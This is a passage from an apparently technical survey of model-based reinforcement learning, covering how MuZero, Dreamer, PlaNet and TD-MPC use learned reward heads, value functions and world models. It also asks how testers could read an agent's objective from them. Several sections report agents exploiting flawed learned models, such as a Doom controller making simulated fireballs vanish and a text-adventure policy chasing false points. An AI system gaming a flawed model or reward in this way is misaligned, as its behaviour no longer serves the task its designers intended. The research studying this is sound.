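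Suppose move A has a rescaled return of 0.6 and a prior of 0.2, while move B has a return of 0.5 and a prior of 0.8. After 25 visits to each, which together make up about a whole Atari search, A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.77, so the search keeps exploring B despite its lower return. After 400 visits to each, A leads by 0.62 to 0.57, so in a longer search A's higher return can outweigh B's higher prior.

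The rescaling also means that doubling every predicted reward and value would leave the search unchanged. The same was true of the latent reward maps in value iteration networks. MuZero's predicted rewards have meaningful units only because training fits them to labels.

When the walk reaches an action that the search hasn't tried yet, $g$ computes its reward and next state, and $f$ computes a prior and a value for the new state. This is the expansion step. The search then backs up the result along the path. Say the path has two actions, with $\gamma = 0.9$:

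- The action at the root has a predicted reward of 0.5.
- The next action has a predicted reward of 1 and leads to a new state with a value of 2.

The return for the later action is $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$, and the return for the action at the root is $0.5 + 0.9 \times 2.8 = 3.02$. If the root action already had three visits with a mean return of 2.62, its new mean is $(3 \times 2.62 + 3.02)/4 = 2.72$, and its visit count rises to four.

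(The equations that Schrittwieser and colleagues print start each sum one reward later, which would leave the 0.5 out of the root action's $Q$. The example follows the usual definition. Anyone measuring how much the reward head affects the search should check which version their code uses.)

Of the 3.02, the reward head supplies 1.4 and the value function 1.62. The value function's share is usually much greater in Atari, where $\gamma$ is 0.997. If rewards arrive at a steady rate, the first ten steps contribute about 3% of the return, so a search ten steps deep gets the other 97% from the value function. The difference between two moves may still come from a reward within those ten steps.

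After the last simulation, MuZero chooses its move by visit count:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/T}}.$$

With 30, 15 and 5 visits and a temperature $T$ of 1, the three moves have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At $T = 0.25$, the setting for the last quarter of Atari training, the most visited move has a probability of 0.94. Reward and value thus affect the choice only through the visit counts, which also depend on the prior.

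### Three losses and a missing one

To train the model, Schrittwieser and colleagues take a stretch of recorded play, encode its first position and run $g$ for five steps with the actions that the agent really took. At each step they compare the three outputs with targets:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\big[\,\ell_{\text{reward}}(k) + \ell_{\text{value}}(k) + \ell_{\text{policy}}(k)\,\big] + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

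Each $\ell(k)$ measures how far one output is from its target at imagined step $k$, and the last term keeps the network's weights small. The table gives the targets.

| Output | Target in Atari | Target in Go, chess and shogi |
|---|---|---|
| Reward $r$ | The observed reward | None |
| Value $v$ | Ten observed rewards, plus the discounted value that the search gave the position reached after them | The result of the game: −1, 0 or 1 |
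| Policy prior $\mathbf p$ | Each move's share of the visits in the search | The same |

The policy prior learns to predict where the search will go, so later searches start from a better prior. The value target in Atari also depends partly on MuZero's own predictions, because it ends with a search value computed from the model's predicted rewards and values. Only the reward target comes entirely from the environment.

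Schrittwieser and colleagues omit the reward loss for board games, according to their appendix on training, and set it to 0 in their summary of the equations. A footnote in the main text mentions a squared error for rewards in these games, but the two more detailed passages both leave it out. The games give no reward until the end, and the value function already predicts the result. The chess, shogi and Go agents therefore have no trained reward head, and a tester would have to look for their objective in the value function.

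An objective other than winning is harder to detect in MuZero's predicted values. The value of a chess position depends on what counts as winning and on how both sides will play from there. A low value for a position that strong players consider won could mean either that the network misestimated the position or that training led it to track something other than winning.

Even in Atari, the reward head learns only from rewards the agent receives. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must survive a long series of obstacles before scoring, MuZero averaged 0 points and human testers about 4,750. If MuZero also rarely scored during training, nearly all its reward labels were 0. Its reward head could then predict rewards almost perfectly in the agent's own games without having learned anything about the treasure that the game rewards.

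### Models that are wrong about everything except value

None of these losses requires a latent state to resemble a real screen or board. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what such a model does have to get right. Take a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. A model with rewards $r$ and transitions $p$ can look one step ahead and update that number:

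$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s) = \mathbb E\,[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,], \qquad A \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s),\; S' \sim p(\cdot \mid s, A).$$

Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and functions if their Bellman operators $\mathcal T_\pi$ produce the same updates for every policy and function in the set.

Suppose a door leads to a kitchen but the model predicts a garage. If both rooms have a value of 5, the update is correct and the mistake doesn't affect planning with those values. Adding a function that assigns 5 to the kitchen and 0 to the garage would reveal the mistake.

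Each added policy or function leaves fewer equivalent models. Grimm and colleagues show that when the rewards are known, the equivalent transition models form a set with at most $|S|\,(|S||A| - mk)$ dimensions, given $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions. The four-cell corridor from the previous section has two actions, and without any constraint its transition models have 24 dimensions. Two policies and two functions leave at most 16 dimensions, a third function leaves at most 8, and a fourth leaves only the true transitions.

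The rewards in a value-equivalent model can also differ from the real ones. For example, suppose a corridor gives a reward of 0 for the first step and 1 for the second, and then ends. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a model in which the first step gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the task assigns every cell its correct value. MuZero's reward loss rules this model out in Atari, because the label for the first step is 0. A system trained only on values could learn it, and a tester would then find a misplaced reward in an agent that plans well. In their experiments, Grimm and colleagues avoided the problem by fitting the rewards directly and using value equivalence only for the transitions.

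*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) develops the idea further. A model is proper value equivalent if every policy in a given set has the same value function in the model as in the environment. Even when the set contains all policies, many different models can meet this condition, and planning in any of them yields an optimal policy for the environment. In a small four-room grid, one such model contained many diagonal moves that are impossible in the environment. Its errors balanced out, so every policy still had the right value.

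MuZero comes with a weaker guarantee. Grimm and colleagues show that, for a simplified version of its loss and under a smoothness assumption,

$$C \cdot \mathbb E\,[\text{loss}] \;\ge\; \big\lVert v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal T}^{K}_\pi v_\pi \big\rVert^2,$$

where $\tilde{\mathcal T}^{K}_\pi$ is $K$ steps of lookahead in the learned model and $C$ is a constant. A low loss therefore means accurate values, but only for the one policy $\pi$ that collected the data. The guarantee of optimal planning requires accurate values for all deterministic policies. If the best policy is not among those the model gets right, the search may underrate it and never find it. Grimm and colleagues added a loss for the values of stored past policies, which gave a small improvement on Atari.

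### Whether the loss leads to the right model

Even with unlimited data, the model that minimizes a loss might be wrong. According to *$\lambda$-models* (2023), this happens with MuZero's loss in environments with random transitions, where MuZero would fail to learn the correct values even if its model were perfect. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to randomness in the model rather than in the environment.

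Take a gamble that leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. A perfect random model imagines each of them half the time. But its draws are independent of what really happens, so half the time it imagines the wrong one and the squared error is 100, which makes 50 on average. A model that always moves to an imaginary state worth 5 has a squared error of 25 every time. In general the expected loss is

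$$\big(\mathbb E_{\text{model}}[V] - \mathbb E_{\text{env}}[V]\big)^2 + \text{Var}_{\text{model}}(V) + \text{Var}_{\text{env}}(V),$$

and the middle term penalizes the model for being random, however accurate it is.

MuZero uses the same loss to train the value function, which makes the problem worse. When the model predicts the good outcome and the bad one occurs, training lowers the value of the good outcome. In the reverse case, it raises the value of the bad one, so both values drift toward 5. The value loss on freshly encoded positions counteracts this drift, though probably only in part. A tester who read those values might therefore conclude that the agent is nearly indifferent to the gamble's outcome, when the apparent indifference is a side effect of the loss.

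The original MuZero avoids this problem because its dynamics function is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues classify its loss as calibrated in that case, meaning that a wrong model can't score better than an available correct one. They also prove that, under continuity conditions, a deterministic model can predict the correct expected value one step ahead even in a random environment. It does this by moving to a state like the imaginary one worth 5. A tester trying to interpret that latent state would be looking for a situation that may never occur in the game. Later extensions with random models, including a version of MuZero for games of chance, kept the same loss and are exposed to the problem.

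Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by estimating the model's variance from several samples and subtracting it. This gave the most accurate values on 1,000 small random MDPs, except where transitions were nearly deterministic. It also clearly helped a MuZero-style agent control simulated humanoids, but made less difference for simulated dogs. The small-MDP tests used the true reward function, so they aren't evidence about learned rewards.

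### How accurate the predicted rewards are

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured the errors of trained agents in three deterministic environments. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, 30 on Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. (Their table of settings lists only ten random seeds for Breakout.) From a given position, they compared the rewards that a sequence of $H$ actions really earned with the rewards that the model predicted for it:

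$$\left|\; \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k \hat r_{t+k} \;\right|.$$

They first tested each agent's model on the policy that had collected its training data, where the model should be most accurate. They measured its errors up to 10 steps ahead in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and up to 5 in Breakout, the same horizons they had used in training. The errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily over longer ones, so the models were not fully value equivalent even for the agents' own behavior.

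He and colleagues then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two environments. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the larger the model's error, in all three environments and at all stages of training. They also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were very inaccurate for the better policies that came later. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps were too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

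These figures combine two kinds of error, so they don't measure only the reward head's distance from the environment's reward. The reward head may assign the wrong reward to a situation, or the dynamics function may have drifted to a latent state that represents a different situation. In the standard version of Cart Pole, each step gives a reward of 1 until the pole falls, so an error in the total most likely comes from a mistake about the physics that determine when the pole falls.

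The measure can also hide mistakes. If the model predicts a point in Breakout one step late, the reward head is wrong on two steps out of five, but the two totals differ by only about 0.003 at a discount of 0.997.

Errors at short horizons are better evidence about the reward head itself. At $H = 1$, the total is a single reward predicted from a freshly encoded position, so no drift has built up. Since errors were near zero over short horizons, the reward head is probably accurate on familiar positions, and much of the later error probably comes from drift. A tester could check this by re-encoding the real screen at every step and comparing the one-step predictions with those from the uninterrupted run.

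### Searching without the policy prior

An inaccurate model might still be good enough to plan with. To test this, He and colleagues removed the value function from the search. They scored each new state by playing random moves in the model and adding up the predicted rewards, so the scores depended only on the reward head and the dynamics. They ran this search both with the policy prior and with equal prior probabilities for all moves, a version they call free search. For comparison, they ran the same searches in the true environment.

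Free search in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It had some success in Cart Pole, but much less than free search in the true environment. With the policy prior restored, planning in the learned model gave limited improvements over the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but never beat it in Breakout.

This is partly because the prior keeps the search in places where the model is accurate. In Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps, simulations guided by the prior had smaller prediction errors than unguided ones. The prior learns to imitate the agent's behavior, and the model is most accurate for that behavior.

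These results count against treating a MuZero agent's predicted rewards as its whole objective. If they were its whole objective, a search that maximized them from scratch should have produced behavior like the agent's, but in two of the three environments it produced nothing useful. This failure doesn't show that the reward head had learned a wrong objective. A thorough search for high predicted reward tends to find the plans whose reward is most overestimated, and those overestimates may come from errors in the learned dynamics.

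The agents that He and colleagues studied played substantially better with their normal search than with the prior alone. The gain may have come largely from the value function that the experiment removed. Hamrick and colleagues had found that search after training adds little in most domains. He and colleagues suggest that the model may help mainly by giving the network a richer way to represent values and policies.

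Their agents were small: a latent state in Cart Pole has just eight numbers. The results were different for DeepMind's Go agent. Schrittwieser and colleagues let it search for up to ten seconds a move, about 100 times as long as in training, and it still played as well as AlphaZero did with the true rules. Its search used the value function and the policy prior, so this doesn't contradict the failure of free search, but so much extra searching would probably have hurt its play if the model were badly wrong. In Atari, performance stopped improving at around 100 simulations.

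### Turning latent states back into pictures

Several researchers have added a decoder network to MuZero to turn its latent states back into images of the game. De Vries and colleagues did so in *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) and found that the latent states predicted by the dynamics function often diverge from those the representation function produces for the same moment. They proposed extra training losses to reduce this divergence. This account of their work comes from *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024), a larger study of the same kind covering 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong.

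Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the agent, so gradient descent also pushed the latent states to hold the information the decoder needed. For the Atari games, they added a loss that aligns predicted latent states with encoded ones. The resulting agents played about as well as plain MuZero agents, scoring 359 against 383 in Breakout and 19.7 against 20.1 in Pong. But their latent states are probably easier to decode, so the results are best read as an upper limit on what a decoder could recover from plain MuZero.

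Decoded Go and Gomoku positions were accurate at first and blurred after about 20 imagined moves. The Atari images kept their quality for roughly the five steps used in training and then got much worse. In Breakout, the decoder failed to show the ball even in freshly encoded positions, though the agent could hardly have scored 359 without tracking it. The ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out adds very little to the decoder's error. A tool for finding objectives could likewise miss a small feature that the agent's behavior depends on.

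Guei and colleagues also measured reward errors in the Atari games at each step instead of adding them up. In Pong, the errors spiked at regular intervals because the model predicted the points at slightly the wrong moments. Timing errors like these nearly disappear in He and colleagues' totals.

MuZero excludes illegal moves only at the root of the search tree, and its simulations can continue after the game is over. The Gomoku search trees therefore included stones placed on occupied points and moves played after one side had won. In one displayed tree, Black completes five in a row and White then does the same. The predicted value does not change after White's five in a row, and it still favors Black several moves later.

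Across 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game, because training treats a finished game as a state that never changes and keeps its result. The example also suggests that the value function tracks who won the game, though it is only one tree. A network that had learned only to assign high values to rows of five should have responded to White's row.

Guei and colleagues think MuZero can play well with an inaccurate model because the search averages many values, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. Averaging reduced the errors in Go but not in Pong, where they all tended in the same direction. The agent still got top scores in Pong because the game is easy. Larger searches continued to help in Go and Gomoku, but performance in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man fell once the search used thousands of simulations.

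## Dreamer and related agents: a reward model used to train or plan in imagination

Dreamer has much the same parts as MuZero, including a reward head, but it looks ahead only during training, whereas MuZero looks ahead before every move. During training, Dreamer generates imaginary experience and learns a policy from it. Afterwards it acts from the policy alone. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, tested the third version, DreamerV3, on more than 150 tasks with a single set of settings. DreamerV3 also learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data, which to their knowledge no agent had done before.

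### Learning from imagined experience

DreamerV3 consists of a world model, a critic (its value function) and an actor (its policy). The world model has six parts:

- The encoder turns the current image and the agent's memory $h_t$ into a code $z_t$.
- The sequence model updates the memory from the last code and action: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$.
- The dynamics predictor guesses $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone, so the model can continue without new images.
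- The reward head predicts the reward from $h_t$ and $z_t$, which together form the latent state $s_t$.
- The continue predictor estimates whether the episode goes on.
- The decoder reconstructs the image from the latent state.

Training fits these parts to recorded play. MuZero's latent states only have to support predictions of reward, value and policy, but Dreamer's must also hold enough information for a decoder to reconstruct the screen. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) blocked different training signals in turn and found that performance depended mostly on image reconstruction, and less on reward and value prediction. The decoder also lets a tester see the imagined situation that the reward head is scoring.

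Dreamer's reward head, like MuZero's, outputs probabilities for a fixed set of values, called bins, and predicts their probability-weighted average. The bins run from about −485 million to 485 million and are closest together around zero. In training, each observed reward becomes a label split between the two nearest bins. If neighboring bins were at 0 and 1.5, the label for a reward of 1 would put a third of the probability on 0 and two thirds on 1.5. Hafner and colleagues call this a two-hot loss. It lets one network handle tasks with very different reward sizes.

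The actor and critic then learn from imagined play:

1. The encoder turns a recorded moment into a latent state.
2. The actor picks an action, and the world model produces the next latent state without drawing an image.
3. The reward head supplies a reward $r$, the continue predictor a flag $c$ (1 if the episode goes on, 0 if it ends) and the critic a value $v$.
4. The agent repeats steps 2 and 3 over a horizon of 16 steps.
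5. Working backward from the last step, the algorithm computes a return for each imagined state.

The return mixes predicted rewards with the critic's estimates:

$$R_t^\lambda = r_t + \gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1}^\lambda\big), \qquad R_T^\lambda = v_T.$$

(Hafner and colleagues print $v_t$ inside the bracket, but the standard definition, used here, has the value of the next state.) The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how much the return relies on the imagined future rather than on the critic's estimate of the next state's value.

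With the two rewards from the MuZero example, 0.5 and then 1, $\gamma = 0.9$, and a final state worth 2, the return at the second step is $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$. If $\lambda = 0.5$ and the critic's estimate for the second state is 2, the return at the first step is $0.5 + 0.9\,(0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 2.8) = 2.66$. If the critic's estimate for the first state is also 2, the imagined action's return is 0.66 higher than expected, so training makes the actor more likely to choose that action.

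Before this update, the algorithm divides the advantage (here 0.66) by the range of recent returns if that range exceeds 1. For tasks with large returns, doubling every predicted reward and value would therefore not change the actor's updates, just as it does not change MuZero's search.

When Dreamer plays, it samples actions from the actor "without lookahead," as Hafner and colleagues put it. The encoder and sequence model still run, because the actor needs a latent state, but the agent does no search. The reward head shapes the actor only during training, so deleting it afterward would not change the agent's actions. This makes the actor a useful control case for tools that look for objectives.

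### Does the critic see real rewards?

In the published DreamerV3, the critic learns from both predicted and real rewards. One loss, with a weight of 1, trains it on imagined trajectories and predicted rewards. A second, with a weight of 0.3, trains it on recorded trajectories and the environment's rewards. Hafner and colleagues included the second loss for environments where rewards are hard to predict.

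Suppose the reward head wrongly predicts 0 for a diamond worth 1. In the state just before the diamond, imagined play gives the critic a target of 0 and recorded play gives it a target of 1. With equal amounts of each, and recorded play weighted 0.3 times as heavily, the critic would settle at $0.3/1.3 \approx 0.23$. The actor could then learn to approach the diamond even though the reward head predicts no reward for it. But the imagined reward for picking it up would still be 0, so training would do little to teach the actor to take the last step. A tester would have to examine both the critic and the reward head to explain such an agent's behavior.

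Dreamer 4, described by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, removes this second route. It learns Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never interacts with the game during training. Training has three phases:

1. A large world model learns to predict video from past frames and actions.
2. A policy head learns to imitate the players, and a reward head learns to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as obtaining a particular item. Each task has a simple yes-or-no reward, which the researchers derived from events logged in the recordings.
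3. The policy improves through reinforcement learning in imagined play, alongside a new value head. The reward head and the world model stay fixed.

In the third phase, every reward comes from the reward head, and the agent's mistakes in the game never produce a corrective label. The policy's improvement over imitation can therefore be traced to the reward head, with two qualifications. The policy update uses only the sign of the advantage, so an action that beats expectations by 0.01 counts as much as one that beats them by 10. Training also penalizes the policy for straying from the imitation policy, so some of its habits come from the human players rather than from the predicted rewards.

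Training in imagination improved play in the real game. Over 1,000 hour-long episodes, the agent made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of cases and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it obtained a diamond in 0.7%. A vision-language model that Hafner and colleagues trained to imitate the same players made an iron pickaxe in 11%. The predicted rewards must have been accurate enough to be worth maximizing, though we can't tell from success rates which ones were wrong. The researchers also used a fixed sequence of prompts to set the agent's next task, so they supplied the order of steps toward a diamond, and the reward head only had to recognize each step. This makes testing easier, because a tester can query the same network about 20 different known tasks.

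### Agents that plan before they act

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet (Deep Planning Network), whose world model Dreamer's descends from. PlaNet has no policy or value network. Instead, it uses the cross-entropy method to search for a good sequence of actions at every step. The planner samples many action sequences at random, simulates each one with the world model and adds up the predicted rewards. It then samples a new round of sequences centered on the best ones. After several rounds, it takes the first action of the average plan, receives a new image and starts again.

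PlaNet fits the idea of a readable objective better than any other agent with a reward head discussed so far, because its planner maximizes only the sum of predicted rewards up to a fixed horizon. If it plans ten steps ahead, a reward eleven steps away has no effect on its choice. On six simulated control tasks, it outperformed A3C, a standard model-free agent, with about 200 times less experience on average. Free search over predicted rewards failed in two of three environments with MuZero's model. It may have worked for PlaNet because of how PlaNet trains its model, or because of the tasks.

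TD-MPC looks further by adding a value function. Its planner scores a sequence of $H$ actions, according to *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022), by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, \hat r_t + \gamma^H Q(z_H, a_H),$$

where $\hat r_t$ is a predicted reward and $Q$ estimates the return after the plan ends. Early in training the planner looks only one step ahead, and the horizon grows as the model improves, because errors in a poor model would otherwise dominate the plan.

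Like its predecessor TD-MPC, the agent introduced in *TD-MPC2* (2023) plans with its learned model before acting. *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025) lists its five parts: an encoder, latent dynamics, a reward head, a terminal value and a policy prior. It has no decoder. Training penalizes errors in the predicted reward, value and next latent state, according to the simplified account in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The planner samples action sequences, including some suggested by the policy prior, and shifts later samples toward a weighted average of the best ones. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports a performance gap between this planner and the policy network acting alone.

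The four agents give the reward head different roles:

| Agent | What scores an imagined future? | Does the reward head affect a trained agent's next action? | Which rewards train the value function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Predicted rewards and critic | No | Predicted, with some observed |
| Dreamer 4 | Predicted rewards and value head | No | Predicted only |
| PlaNet | Predicted rewards | Yes | It has no value function |
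| TD-MPC2 | Predicted rewards and terminal value | Yes | Observed |

TD-MPC2 learns about the task's reward twice, once through its reward head and once through its value function, and the two can disagree. A reward that the reward head fails to predict may still affect the plan if it falls beyond the planning horizon, where the planner relies on the value function.

### Rewards that the head leaves out

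A reward head trained on labels can still fail to match the environment's reward. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) plotted DreamerV3's predictions against the true rewards over whole episodes in four environments with sparse (infrequent) rewards, and found that the head missed many of them. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft, it failed to predict most of the 24 sources of reward. Lee and colleagues count Crafter as deterministic and fully observable, so hidden information can't easily explain the failure there.

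They suspect that the usual squared-error loss encourages omission. Suppose the true rewards over five steps are

$$(0,\,0,\,1,\,0,\,0).$$

If the head predicts the reward one step late, it predicts 0 where the reward was 1 and 1 where the reward was 0, for a total squared error of $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$. If it predicts 0 throughout, it makes only the first error, for a total of 1. The loss is therefore twice as large for the late prediction, even though a late prediction would serve the agent much better than no prediction.

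The head's third option is to hedge by spreading its prediction over several steps. If its inputs show only that the reward will fall on one of two steps, with equal probability, predicting 0.5 on both gives a squared error of $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, compared with 1 for omission. With $n$ equally likely steps, the best prediction is $1/n$ on each, and the error is $1 - 1/n$. Omission is therefore never the best choice under squared error when the inputs show that a reward is near, but the advantage of hedging shrinks quickly as $n$ grows. With ten steps the error is already 0.9, and if the event is rare, training includes few examples from which the head could learn so small an improvement.

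DreamerV3 uses the two-hot loss, whose best prediction has the same average. Lee and colleagues also tried squared and absolute error on RoboDesk, a simulated robot desk, but reward prediction remained difficult with both. Absolute error clearly hurt performance. This fits the arithmetic, because under absolute error, spreading the predicted reward over two steps produces as much error as omitting it, and spreading it over three or more produces more.

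### Policies that stop where the predictions stop

The missed rewards affected the agents' behavior. In RoboDesk, the robot had to push a block into a bin, push another off the table and press a button, in that order. Each completed task earned 300 points, and progress earned about 0 to 10 points per step. The head did not reliably detect completion of the second task, and the policy got stuck after learning the first. In another simulation, a wheel loader had to drop rocks into a dump truck. The head missed the reward for successful dumping, and the policy often dropped the rocks outside the truck.

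Lee and colleagues then replaced each recorded reward with a weighted average of the rewards around it. Spread evenly over nine steps, a reward of 1 becomes nine rewards of 1/9. Predicting the smoothed reward one step late now gives a total squared error of $2 \times (1/9)^2 \approx 0.02$, while predicting zero throughout gives a larger error of $9 \times (1/9)^2 \approx 0.11$. They tried uniform smoothing, Gaussian (bell-shaped) smoothing and an exponential moving average, which spreads each reward only forward in time.

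With uniform and Gaussian smoothing, the agents learned faster and performed better on RoboDesk, the loader task, and a task in which a robot hand turns a block. Since only the reward labels had changed, this is good evidence that the reward head was limiting the policy, and that the policy followed the predicted reward where it differed from the real one. A larger reward network made almost no difference. Training the network on more recordings that contained sparse rewards helped, but less than smoothing did. On common benchmarks where rewards were easier to predict, smoothing made little difference.

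Lee and colleagues say that in the version of DreamerV3 they tested, the critic learned about reward only through the reward head. The replay loss in the 2025 version gives real rewards another route to the actor, so the same omissions might do less damage there.

In Crafter, smoothing improved reward prediction on 15 of the 19 subtasks that the agents ever completed, but the agent's score fell with Gaussian and uniform smoothing. Only the moving average avoided the drop. Lee and colleagues suspect that false positives caused it, because Gaussian and uniform smoothing require the reward head to anticipate rewards that haven't happened yet, and it may predict some that never come. To test this, they compared smoothing over past rewards only, future rewards only, and both. Smoothing over past rewards produced fewer false positives and the best scores, while smoothing over future rewards gave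 the worst scores.

The 15 of 19 figure also somewhat overstates the benefit of smoothing. A prediction counted as correct if it exceeded half the target at the exact time step. For an ordinary reward of 1, that threshold was 0.5, but Gaussian smoothing at the study's settings lowers the peak to about 0.13 and the threshold to about 0.07. A hedged prediction of 0.1 would fail without smoothing and pass with it. Comparing reward totals over several steps would avoid this problem but hide timing errors, as the MuZero measurements did, so a tester needs the totals as well as the hit rate and the false positives.

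Smoothing also changes the agent's learning target. The agent never receives the original rewards, so a perfect reward head would predict the smoothed rewards, which differ from the environment's rewards at almost every step around an event. Lee and colleagues prove that smoothing over past rewards, a case of potential-based shaping, preserves the best policy if the state includes the agent's history.

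### When the agent exploits its model

An agent trained in imagination can fail even with accurate rewards if the imagined world is wrong. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned imitation of a level from the video game Doom. Monsters shoot fireballs across a room, and the agent scores one point for every time step it stays alive, up to 2,100. They considered the task solved at an average score above 750.

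Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained a recurrent network on them to predict the next latent state and whether the agent dies. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to find weights for a very simple controller that let it survive as long as possible in the game simulated by the network. The controller had 1,088 parameters, according to the longer account in *World Models* (2018). In early experiments, it found ways to move that kept the simulated monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they began to form, but these did not work in the real game.

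The model had no reward head because the score was the time until predicted death. This scoring rule was correct, but the model simulated the game's physics incorrectly. The controller could also read the model's hidden state, which made the model's weaknesses easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

To address this, they made the imagined game less predictable. The network predicts a range of possible next states, and a temperature setting controls how random the choice among them is. They trained a controller at each of several temperatures and tested each one over 100 episodes of the real game.

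| Temperature | Average score in the imagined game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers with almost perfect imagined scores did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which scores 210. Raising the temperature made the tricks unreliable and forced the controllers to learn to dodge. At a temperature of 1.30, the imagined game became so hard that performance began to fall again.

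The failure at the lowest temperature, 0.10, is different from the vanishing fireballs. *World Models* explains that the imagined monsters never shoot at this setting, whatever the agent does, because the model always stays with the most likely continuation. The controller scored 2,086 without any trick, since nothing in its training could kill it. In either case, someone who watched only the real game would have trouble guessing that evolution had selected the controller for survival.

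### Wrong physics can look like a wrong goal

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives this problem a formal definition. Let $J_{\mathcal T}(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true transitions and $J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi)$ its return under the model's. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies for which

$$J_{\mathcal T}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi).$$

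The section on value iteration networks gives an example, a planner that walked into a hole to avoid a 71-move detour. Its reward was exact, but the hole scored higher than the detour under its model and lower in the actual environment.

The definition concerns how policies are ranked, so even a model with large errors is safe if it never reverses the order of two policies. But if policies may change their behavior over time, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the environment does, or either the model or the environment ranks them all as equal. This means that a reversed pair exists, but training may not find it. Under a looser definition that ignores small reversals, planning can be safe within a certain horizon.

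The same work also shows that for any exploitable pair, one can construct a different reward function that also prefers the worse policy under the true transitions. An observer who only sees an agent choose $\pi'$ over $\pi$ therefore can't tell whether its reward function or its transition model is wrong. In Dreamer or TD-MPC2, a tester can at least query the reward head and the dynamics model separately.

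Researchers have paid more attention to the dynamics model than to the reward model. *RENEW* (2026) calls exploitation the central vulnerability of model-based reinforcement learning and proposes a repair based on preferences, but deals only with the dynamics. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes a failure in which a model generates plausible video while ignoring the agent's actions. It tests for this by shuffling the actions and checking whether the prediction error changes. An agent that imagines futures with such a model can't learn which action earns a reward, however accurate its reward head is.

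Reward errors still occur in newer systems. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) shows a rollout in which a policy plays a text adventure inside a learned model and tries to dance in a closet. The model responds that dancing is impossible there but awards ten points anyway. The policy infers that silly actions earn points and tries singing next. Unlike the Doom controller, it was following a false reward. This single example doesn't show how common such errors are.

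Designers have also tried to make planners more cautious. The baseline planner in *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), a version of TD-MPC, scores the end of a plan by averaging two critics drawn at random from a set. The modified planner lowers this score when critics disagree. This penalty should discourage plans that look good only because one critic is mistaken. It also becomes part of what the planner maximizes, so an answer key for such an agent would have to include it along with the predicted rewards and values.

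## Whether the reward model, the value function or the policy decides the action

MuZero and TD-MPC2 choose each action using a reward head, a value function and a policy network. After successful training, all three usually favor the same action, so testers can't tell from ordinary play which one determined the choice. To use the reward head as an answer key, they need to know whether the agent would act differently if the predicted rewards changed.

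### How much of a plan's score is reward

A planner that looks $H$ steps ahead, like the one in TD-MPC, gives each path a score $G$, which is the sum of the path's discounted predicted rewards plus $\gamma^H$ times the value of its final state.

Suppose every step earns the same reward $r$. The whole future is then worth $r/(1-\gamma)$, and the first $H$ steps supply a share of

$$1 - \gamma^H.$$

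At MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997, the first 5 steps supply about 1.5% of the return and the first 15 about 4.4%. The value function supplies the rest. A search would have to look 231 steps ahead for predicted rewards to make up half the score. Lowering the discount to 0.97 raises the 5-step and 15-step shares to 14% and 37%.

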